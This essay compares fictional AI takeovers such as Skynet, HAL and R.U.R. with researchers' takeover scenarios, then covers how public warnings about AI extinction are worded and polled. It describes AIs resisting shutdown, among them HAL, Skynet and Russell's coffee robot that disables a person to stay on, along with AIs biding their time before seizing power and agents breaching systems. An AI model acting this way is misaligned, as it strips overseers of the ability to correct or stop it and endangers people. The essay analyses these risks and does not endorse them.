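Most people see machines take over in films long before they encounter arguments about whether it could happen. In the best-known films, people suffer terribly and then win, or at least force a truce. Researchers who expect an AI takeover seldom expect people to win or force a truce.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers kill everyone except one builder. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines that must protect people from harm take over everything difficult or dangerous, until people have nothing left to do. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew on the way to Jupiter. Skynet, a military computer system in *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991), starts a nuclear war. The machines of *The Matrix*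 (1999) and its sequels keep people in pods as a source of power, while a simulation makes them believe they are living ordinary lives in the late twentieth century.

The table compares these stories with four scenarios from researchers.

| Story or scenario | The AI's motive | How evenly matched | Length of the struggle | Who survives | Control regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | To protect itself | Fairly evenly | About 32 years | About half of humanity dies at once; some survivors fight on | Yes, by 2029 |
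| *The Matrix* and sequels | To keep its power supply | Machines far stronger | A century or more | Most people live in pods, some in a free city | No, but a truce |
| *2001* | To protect its mission | Fairly evenly | Hours | One of five astronauts | Yes, on the ship |
| *R.U.R.* | To replace people as masters | Robots far stronger | The last siege takes about a day | One man | No |
| "With Folded Hands" | To keep people safe | No contest | Almost none | Nearly everyone | No |
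| Yudkowsky and Soares | To use the resources people depend on, and to prevent rivals | No contest | Possibly none | Nobody | No |
| Greenblatt | Varies, often with a small wish to spare people | AIs have taken all power | Varies | About half of people on average | No |
| Karnofsky | Goals that conflict with people's | AIs win by numbers | Long preparation, perhaps a short fight | Left open | Left open |
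| Kulveit and colleagues | None needed; competition favours AI | No battle | Gradual | Anyone from everybody to nobody | Perhaps never |

*The Terminator* comes closer to what researchers expect about deaths than about recovery. In *Terminator 2*, three billion people die on the first day, about half the people alive in 1997. Greenblatt also expects an AI takeover to kill half of all people on average, but he expects the survivors to have lost all control, whereas in the films the human resistance has beaten Skynet by 2029. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", almost nobody dies, but humans do not regain control. This is the worse outcome of the two if permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe.

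Williamson's machines also operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy, to make them content. Greenblatt's definition of death includes drastic changes made without consent, so some of these patients might count as dead.

In *R.U.R.*, a character burns the only instructions for making robots, and the robots then kill the people who could have worked them out again. The robots wear out after about twenty years and have no way to replace themselves. About a century later, AI Impacts argued that an AI would have the same problem if it killed everyone too soon.

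### Why the machines attack

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that the danger doesn't look much like *The Terminator*. She thought it was ridiculous to imagine robots would "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come after people with guns. In 2018, the podcaster Sam Harris dismissed the "Terminator scenario" of spontaneously malicious machines as a straw man, and his guest, Yudkowsky, agreed that nobody sensible was predicting it.

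In the Terminator films, Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the films' dialogue in 2022. In the first film, a soldier from the future says that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, Skynet starts learning at an alarming speed, and its operators panic and "try to pull the plug". Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. The journalist Matthew Yglesias notes in *The case for Terminator analogies* (Slow Boring, 2022) that Skynet reaches the conclusion that everyone is a threat through its own reasoning in the first film, whereas in the second people really are a threat to it.

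This is the instrumental reasoning that worries researchers, and HAL reasons similarly. It learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and it thinks this would endanger the mission.

skluug suspects that people are remembering *The Matrix*, in which a computer program gives a disgusted speech comparing humanity to a plague. Even there, the machines mainly want electricity. Some stories do fit Piper's description. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer called AM hates people so much that it keeps the last five alive in order to torture them.

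Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador understood Skynet's motive correctly but rejected the story. They wrote in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. But female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so LeCun and Zador see no reason to expect them to have one unless somebody builds it in.

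Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that an AI could resist being switched off without having an instinct to do so. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, but the robot can press a button to disable the person first. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance of being switched off is *p*, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* on average, while pressing the button is worth 1. So the robot presses the button whenever *p* is above zero.

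Zador answered that people might retaliate, and LeCun that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards. Both replies fit into the same sum. If *r* is the chance that retaliation stops the robot, and *h* is how much its designers have made it care about not hurting anyone, pressing the button is worth 1 − *r* − *h*. The robot then presses it only if

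*p* > *r* + *h*.

People are safe as long as they can retaliate strongly enough or the safeguards are good enough. Retaliation would be a deterrent in a fairly even contest like the one in *The Terminator*. Against an AI that people couldn't hurt, retaliation (*r*) would be close to zero, and people's safety would depend entirely on the safeguards. LeCun expected engineers to correct the safeguards as problems appeared, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought the Facebook example proved his point, because the company had put the wrong goal into a system that billions of people used.

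Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anybody, since it could put a forcefield around its off switch. He meant this as reassurance about murderous robots, and it is a good argument against assuming extinction. But if nobody could ever switch the robot off, humans would have permanently lost control, even if nobody died. Russell said this was one of the things researchers were trying to avoid.

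The exchange doesn't seem to have settled much. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* mostly sides with Russell and Bengio, who moderated, but finds both sides confused and doubts that the debate changed many minds. Bengio thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

### A fight that people might win

skluug accepts one of the usual objections to the films, which is that Skynet isn't clever enough. After its opening move, it fights a broadly fair war and never invents anything that leaves people helpless. If that is what is wrong with the comparison, skluug argues, the real danger is "worse than Terminator". skluug's explanation for the fair war is that there would be no film if humans didn't stand a chance.

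Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a "good-story bias" in how people judge which disasters are realistic. Hardly anyone makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. Stories about heroes fighting off robots are more entertaining, so that outcome comes to seem more realistic. Bostrom suggests correcting for this by giving more credence to dull disasters and less to exciting ones.

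Yudkowsky and Soares think heroes would have little chance of winning a conflict with a superintelligence. They titled their book's chapter on such a conflict "We'd Lose". In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6* explains why they think a superintelligence would be so hard to contain or keep up with.

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* is about how hard it is to write a story about superintelligent AI. A team of television writers has to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season, and they gradually realise that a believable one would be unbeatable. Shepherd discusses the film on the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024). She has since said, in a post about her next film, *Seat at the Table*, that AI stories, including hers, tend to be so gloomy that they demotivate people.

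Still, fiction can show total defeat. The robots of *R.U.R.* win completely, and the play was an international success. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer joins with its Soviet counterpart and uses nuclear weapons to make both governments obey. It promises to end war and hunger, and it is still in charge when the film ends. In "With Folded Hands", the man who invented the machines tries one last time to stop them and fails.

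A story needs somebody to struggle and time for the struggle, but it doesn't need people to have much chance of winning. *R.U.R.* includes the siege of a house, and Williamson's hero spends much of his story trying to hide his unhappiness from machines that might operate on him. If everybody fell over dead in the same second, as Yudkowsky once described such a defeat, a writer would have almost nothing to write about. Popular films probably understate how one-sided a superintelligence's victory would be, but saying the same of fiction as a whole would be too strong.

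It also assumes that the AI is a superintelligence. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario are no smarter than people. If they attacked too early, or some of them sided with people, the result could look quite like Skynet's war.

The journalist Dylan Matthews cited Christiano's 2019 essay as evidence that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*. Matthews took the essay's description of AIs seeking "influence" to mean that they would persuade people. Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources, including the military, and that the second half of his essay "really is more like Terminator".

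For anyone who expects people to lose control gradually, the films are misleadingly dramatic. Kulveit's scenario doesn't require violence. "With Folded Hands" is closer to that scenario. Its hero sells an older kind of robot, and the new machines put him out of business before he signs his property over to them. But he understands fairly soon what is happening, and people who lose control gradually might not.

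*Untold AI video* is part of a project that compared screen stories about AI with the recommendations in researchers' manifestos. It counts 29 recommendations that the stories never convey. This suggests that screenwriters leave out a lot of what worries researchers, although the manifestos cover much more than takeovers.

### Whether the comparison helps

skluug thinks it is misleading to tell people that the danger isn't like *The Terminator*. If you say that and then describe machines exterminating humanity, your listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood you or you are hiding something. People call the film silly largely because an AI wipes out most of humanity in it, and that is the part some researchers take seriously.

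Yglesias, who interviewed Piper on that 2021 podcast, agrees because most people will never read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but like talking about good films. He would add that the worry is about Skynet and the nuclear war, which happens offscreen, rather than androids with shotguns. He also likes the third Terminator film, which reveals that blowing up the laboratory in the second only delayed Skynet. He thinks it is realistic that rival armed forces keep building such systems because none of them wants to fall behind.

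Yglesias also makes a weaker argument. AI researchers who see no danger complain that the films frighten people, and he takes this as a sign that worried researchers should use them. The complaint suggests that the films have an effect, but they could frighten people about the wrong thing.

Piper suggested comparing AI developers to the cigarette company Philip Morris. The comparison is a good way to explain how a business can profit from something that harms people, but it is a poor guide to how bad an AI takeover would be, because a government can still ban cigarettes no matter how many people they kill. skluug objected similarly that the threats to humanity's existence look a lot more like Skynet.

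skluug published the best objections from readers of the essay in a follow-up. One reader argued that engineers and government officials decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention, and that many of them already doubt this one. The reader added that a film comparison could make it look as though the speaker got the worry from films. Others said that audiences would picture androids and conclude that the danger comes from robot bodies rather than intelligence. One reader complained that the films spend three hours undermining the real problem for every ten minutes they spend on it. skluug conceded that calling the usual denial "fundamentally dishonest" had been too strong, since two things can be alike in some ways and not in others.

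Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had the same frustration. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that every early article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". She objects that real AI systems have no malevolence, but Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, has none either.

The evidence on officials is mixed. Reynolds (2023) describes how Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, uses the *Terminator* films to think about the dangers of military competition. But John Shanahan, an Air Force general, told Congress that people had to believe AI was "real and not just science fiction". One person who often explains AI risk told skluug that listeners had no trouble setting aside *Terminator*'s time travel and robots, and that the film made the danger feel more real.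 These are all anecdotes, and whether science fiction helps probably depends on the audience.

### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky also objects to using the films as evidence. Long before the 2018 interview, he warned against what he calls generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as if they had really happened. People who have just heard about advanced AI ask whether it didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if that war were history. The film is the example that comes to mind, so it determines which questions they ask, even though they don't believe it was a prophecy.

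A novelist has to choose one course of events and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give a range of probabilities or say "I don't know". Each detail the novelist adds makes the whole story less likely. Suppose the plot of *The Terminator* requires an AI that controls nuclear weapons, a failed attempt to switch it off, enough survivors to form an army, and an army that can win. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, the whole plot would have a chance of about 6%. Yet viewers remember it as one thing, "the Terminator scenario", and ask whether it will happen.

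Yudkowsky admits making the mistake himself. Somebody argued that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer because a character with implants in a Vernor Vinge novel hadn't seemed very powerful. Yudkowsky began to protest that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist.

The same warning applies to the story of Sable, the AI in his book with Soares. It is at least as detailed as anything in *The Terminator*, so it is also very unlikely to happen in just that way. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* advises readers to treat such stories as illustrations rather than arguments, which seems right for Sable too. The story can teach readers how an AI might wait for its moment, but it is no reason to believe that everyone would die.

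### What films do to people's beliefs

Films do not seem to have made most people expect a machine takeover. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in 2020. When asked what comes to mind when they think of AI, 527 chose killer robots, the most common answer after helpful robots. But only 228, fewer than one in five, said AI could take over the world. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to say so than anyone else.

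Those who thought films and television showed AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a possible takeover (about 24% against 19%). Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship, although a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance. The survey can't show which belief came first, and people who already fear AI may find the films more convincing. The same group was also 2.8 times as likely to be optimistic about AI's future, so thinking the films are realistic doesn't seem to mean expecting doom.

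An older survey found a link in the opposite direction. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen, and those who had seen more had more positive attitudes to robots. This may just be because people who like robots watch more films about them.

In an experiment described in Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using the phrase "killer robots" with some of them. Half answered questions about science-fiction films first, to bring the films to mind. Neither the phrase nor the film questions affected opinion overall. Heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The experiment tested the effect of being reminded of films, not of watching them, and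 attitudes to weapons that people still control may be a poor guide to attitudes to losing control of AI.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) found a subtler influence in interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it too. The students could easily describe a terrible future, often just by naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but found it much harder to describe a good one.

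Most of the students didn't expect the films to come true. They thought the films hugely exaggerated a grain of truth, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like a film plot. This supports Piper's view more than skluug's. However, the students weren't listening to anyone argue that the danger was real, and a speaker could tell them that some researchers expect it much sooner.

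One student hadn't seen *The Terminator* but said it had been an influence. Others knew about machine takeovers from friends or internet jokes. If people who haven't seen the films still absorb their stories, surveys that compare them with viewers will miss much of the films' effect.

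## What public warnings should say

MIRI and its allies want public warnings about losing control of AI to state the worst outcome, which is that everyone would die. Other campaigners would start with harms that people already worry about, such as losing their jobs. Some researchers would rather warn of a takeover, because they think many people might survive one.

### Stating the worst outcome plainly

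In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) worldwide. MIRI's communications manager explained that legislators work by compromise, so an ordinary AI bill is likely to get weaker until it can't prevent anything. MIRI expects legislators to pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence "will kill everyone, including their children".

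Several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. Many other organisations already made the moderate case, often with staff who agreed with MIRI in private, and hardly anyone was making the blunt one. Audiences were tired of political messaging and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. Most importantly, MIRI was asking for something so drastic that only the full message could justify it. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

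*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) applies the same reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised friends drafting the bill to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature removed what little force the early drafts had, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway.

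After the veto, one of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians hadn't understood the message. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz was objecting to AI regulation because it would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance because it would protect big companies from new competitors. Both are complaints about regulating an ordinary industry. Soares thinks it was natural to see the bill that way, since people who believed that everyone was about to die would hardly ask for an annual report. He says this mismatch makes the request seem "fishy". He admits that his friend's explanation fits the veto as well as his own does.

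His other evidence is how people reacted to his book with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one didn't have time. Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

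These anecdotes are encouraging, but most elected officials declined to comment on the book, including some who praised it privately. John Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who gave the qualified statement, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but still wanted precautions against the worst case, according to Soares in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*. So a blunt warning can persuade someone to support action without convincing them that everyone will die.

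Soares says that courage concerns the content of a warning, not its tone. A speaker can politely tell a senator that it's fine to disagree, as long as the speaker names the main problem and says how serious they believe it is. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial doesn't do this if they say that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. One reader added that people hear that argument often and have learned to ignore it.

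Another reader, who didn't believe the claim in the book's title, agreed with Soares about speaking plainly. Someone with that view can say just as confidently that the danger is real and that society should do more about it. Following Soares's advice to say what you believe therefore doesn't require accepting MIRI's message that everyone will die. Greenblatt could follow it by saying that he expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average and leave the survivors powerless.

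Plain speaking can also go wrong if the speaker treats a strange claim as obvious. A third reader said that listeners may then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may not feel free to ask why the claim should be true. This reader tries to signal which claims are easier to accept. For example, it is easier to persuade someone that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take people's property.

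A reader who put the chance of doom below 20% had a different complaint about MIRI's strategy, which was that MIRI predicts almost nothing about what would happen before the end, so nobody can check its theory in the meantime. Someone replied that we can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. But another reader pointed out that climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070. The lack of earlier predictions weakens a public warning, because people who are unsure whether to believe it have little to watch for.

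### Leading with jobs and children

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations and two partner organisations, argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. The organisations think this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge the speed of exponential growth, and don't connect extinction to their own lives as readily as they do losing a job or a child's mental health. In the organisations' own tests, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst.

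They still want to address the larger danger. They expect people who mobilise over everyday harms to make AI a more important political issue, and governments then to face demands for structural measures to reduce its risks.

Soares replies that remedies for those harms don't address superintelligence. A government worried about jobs might pay for retraining, and one worried about children might require chatbots to check users' ages, but a company in either country could still build a superintelligence the following year. Soares accepts that the issues overlap somewhat and that pointing this out can build support. But he thinks the world is extremely unlikely to respond adequately to a problem it isn't trying to solve. He also doubts there is time to start with familiar issues and work up to superintelligence.

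He adds that hiding your main worry behind a more popular one is dishonest, and that people tend to notice. This criticism applies to someone who worries most about superintelligence but talks about deepfakes, not to a parents' group that talks about children because it cares about them.

The public reaction to data centres complicates Soares's argument about remedies. He says campaigners are wrong to hope that topics such as data centres' water use can substitute for extinction. But in the first quarter of 2026 alone, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth roughly $130 billion, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In one survey, 77% of people were worried about higher electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centres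 that summer.

Companies need data centres to train more powerful AI, so people who opposed them over electricity bills may have unintentionally slowed AI development more than years of warnings about extinction had. Companies can build elsewhere, though, and cheaper electricity would remove much of the reason to object. Everyday complaints can evidently create political pressure, but Soares seems right that the pressure goes towards fixing the complaint.

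### Naming takeover instead of death

Someone who expects many people to survive an AI takeover can't honestly predict that AI will kill everyone. Researchers in this position have looked for a phrase for an outcome about as bad, but none of the candidates is very good. If they say that AI could disempower humanity, people may answer that capitalism already has. A warning that AI could overthrow the US government might interest security officials, but it understates the danger to everyone else. "A national security emergency" could also mean a war with China. Saying that AI could kill a large share of humanity conveys the deaths but leaves out what happens to the survivors.

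The standard term among experts, "loss of control", leaves out even more. In ordinary speech, losing control is usually temporary. A driver who loses control on ice may get it back a few seconds later. The phrase doesn't convey that people might never regain control, or that anyone might die. Most listeners have also never controlled an AI system, so they could easily think the loss would be a technology company's problem and not theirs.

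"Takeover" is clearer because it at least suggests that somebody else ends up in charge, but it is also more likely to remind people of *The Terminator*.

"Kills everyone" describes the outcome but not how an AI would get the power to do this or why it would use it that way. A listener might picture a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot, or a computer launching missiles by mistake, and conclude that we should guard laboratories and disconnect the missiles. Those measures would do little about an AI that waited until people depended on it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* had to explain that experts worry about two broad routes, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. The phrase also leaves out any period in which people have lost their power but are still alive, which on some forecasts could last for decades.

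Some researchers suspect that most policymakers see little difference between an AI that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If so, speakers who expect some people to survive would gain little by saying that everyone would die, which they don't believe.

### Whether it is honest to predict everyone's death

Soares faced this charge himself in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. A critic pointed out that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences, with near certainty, that superintelligence would kill us all, and that many people understood Soares to be saying the same. The critic thought this claim was false, and argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls the distant galaxies, while Soares had said he cared more about the galaxies. If AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, the critic argued, telling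 people it would was "deceptive rhetoric" that could frighten them into helping with something Soares wanted for a different reason.

The critic compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. In the critic's view, Soares may have been misleading people on purpose, or he may have accepted a convenient claim without checking it as carefully as he would have checked an inconvenient one.

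Soares rejected the charge. He repeated that he hadn't thought about the question in great depth, but as far as he could see, every plausible future for humanity after such a disaster included something he would clearly call death, in which the AI consumed the bodies of "you and all your loved ones".

He accepted that something exotic might happen afterwards, such as aliens restoring the dead, but he didn't think a warning had to mention it. Most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they still tell their friends that a danger will kill them. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome was unlikely. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, would care mainly about themselves and their families.

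The critic said that in that case they disagreed about the facts. An AI could let people keep a small share of its resources, and they wouldn't have to be confined or primitive.

Soares was predicting what he expected, which answers the accusation of deliberate deception. The worry about convenience is harder to dismiss, because whether anyone would survive is central to how people understand his warnings, and he had just said he hadn't examined that question closely. The comparison with an afterlife doesn't help either, because the dispute was about people who might never die.

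The same worry applies to the people he criticises. A researcher who fears superintelligence but talks about jobs because that message tests well is also choosing a claim for its effect on the audience.

### The extinction statement of 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and went on to mention pandemics and nuclear war. Veiga reports that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of their companies.

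The statement mentions extinction but gives no probability, date or cause. This probably made it easier to sign, because people could agree with it whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%, and whether they worried about terrorists using AI or about AI taking over. For the same reason, the public can learn very little from it about what the signatories expected.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about how much attention AI deserves. Readers could easily think it compares severity, which would be misleading, because many people would probably survive a nuclear war.

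The original sentence refers to "other societal-scale risks such as" pandemics and nuclear war. Veiga's 2026 quotation omits those words, which hardly changes the meaning. The sentence is so short that journalists have little to cut.

### The Anthropic researchers' warnings in September 2026

Longer warnings fare worse. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting other people's belief and gave no probability for it.

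Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, stresses that Hubinger and Marks, unlike Coxon, still worked at the company.

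The three warnings differ more than they seem to. Coxon's date is around 2030, while Hubinger's is 2036. Marks's brackets allow for a future in which people survive, presumably without any power. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence that AI helps to build. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger's figure was personal.

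Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Many others will have seen the warnings only in news reports, which changed them in small ways.

| What the researcher wrote | How journalists retold it |
|---|---|
| Coxon: AI "could kill us all" | Huamani: AI could "threaten human life" |
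| Hubinger: more than 10% | Axios, in its explainer: a "non-zero chance" |
| Hubinger: more than 10% | Veiga: Coxon estimated 10% |
| Hubinger: within the next decade | Axios, summing up all three: "this decade" |
| Marks: "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | Nolan: "human extinction" |

Calling AI a threat to human life makes the warning milder, because a gas leak can be one too. So does "non-zero", which describes the chance of almost anything. Leaving out Marks's brackets makes the warning more severe, because it removes the possibility of survivors. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* jokes in its subheading that the odds are slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. That comparison gives an American football fan a better idea of the size of the number than "non-zero" does.

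Nolan also points out that Hubinger's figure is close to one from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. The typical machine learning researcher in that survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control. But Hubinger's figure is considerably more alarming than the survey's 10%, because it is the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while the survey answers include outcomes with survivors.

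The shorthand p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, creates the same confusion. Axios' explainer warns that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It lists estimates from 10% to 99.99% without saying which meaning applies to most of them. Coxon himself called the word "kind of silly" in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and said that serious leaders in the industry were talking about human extinction. The article closes by saying that AI could end "humanity as we know it", which is also vague.

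Critics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon said he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

The response seems at first to support plain speaking. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and 6.1 million people saw it. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about a million people. Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all, and within about 48 hours Ted Cruz, who had earlier complained that regulation would help China, called the risk "scary as hell".

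Lichtenberg gives more credit to the timing. By September the public had turned against data centres, AI agents had recently broken into other companies' systems, and senior colleagues backed Coxon in public. Posts can also spread mainly because they are already spreading, whether or not they are true. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk and has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but his warnings drew no comparable response. Coxon's wording may well have helped, but too many other things had changed to tell how much.

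### Amodei's warning

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published a much milder warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He describes agents as misaligned as those that breached Hugging Face, but more capable. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could keep growing as AI improves. He doesn't mention deaths or give a probability in that passage. Damage of $300 billion would score about 78 on Apollo Research's scale, where extinction scores 100.

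Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, summarised Amodei's warning as a takeover of the internet "as soon as six months from now", and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* had "in as little as six months". Veiga kept the full range of dates. The shorter versions give the earliest date accurately. However, Amodei was describing an extremely expensive cyberattack, and a reader who sees only "take over the internet" could think he meant the end of human control.

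Amodei evidently does not think extinction is impossible. He signed the 2023 statement, and Axios' explainer reports that he has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued against "doomerism". He complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and he said this made a backlash inevitable.

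Coxon gives a less flattering explanation for this sort of restraint, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and express fear in private. He didn't name Amodei, whose September essay does list losing control of AI among the risks.

The essay's warning does fit what Amodei asks for. He wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, then limits on the pace of progress that companies and eventually governments agree on, and he says this doesn't mean halting training. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is a good enough reason for these measures, but it would be a poor reason for the worldwide shutdown that MIRI wants, so MIRI couldn't just use the same warning.

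His warning also gives people something to watch for before it is too late, which MIRI's critics had asked for. By September 2027 it should be easier to judge whether agents could do what he describes. If none has done it by then, that wouldn't prove him wrong, since agents might have the ability without using it, but many people would probably remember his warning as a false alarm.

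## How audiences respond to warnings about AI

In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters around the start of June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely without treating AI as a top issue, so roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction put at least two other issues ahead of AI.

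Warnings about AI can change at least four things, and studies often treat one of them as evidence of another. Belief is what people think will happen and how likely they think it is. Worry is how much the danger troubles them. Priority is where they rank it among other problems. Willingness to act is whether they would sign a petition, change their vote or join a protest. The common survey word "concerned" could refer to any of the first three.

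### Belief, worry and priority in 2023

A YouGov poll found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Someone could give that answer because they thought this was likely, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because they felt anxious about it. Soon afterwards, in 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to separate these reasons.

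In April, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults how likely they thought extinction from AI was and, separately, how much they worried about AI. It estimated that 22% of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% thought so within ten. About 28% worried at least a fair amount in daily life about any kind of negative effect from AI. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

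The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement at the end of May. A few days later, Rethink Priorities polled another 2,407 adults and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Half would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% or more. But the share who worried at least a fair amount had only risen to 32%. It is easy to agree that something should be "a global priority" because nobody has to say which other problem should get less attention. Both polls used volunteers from an online panel, weighted to resemble the population.

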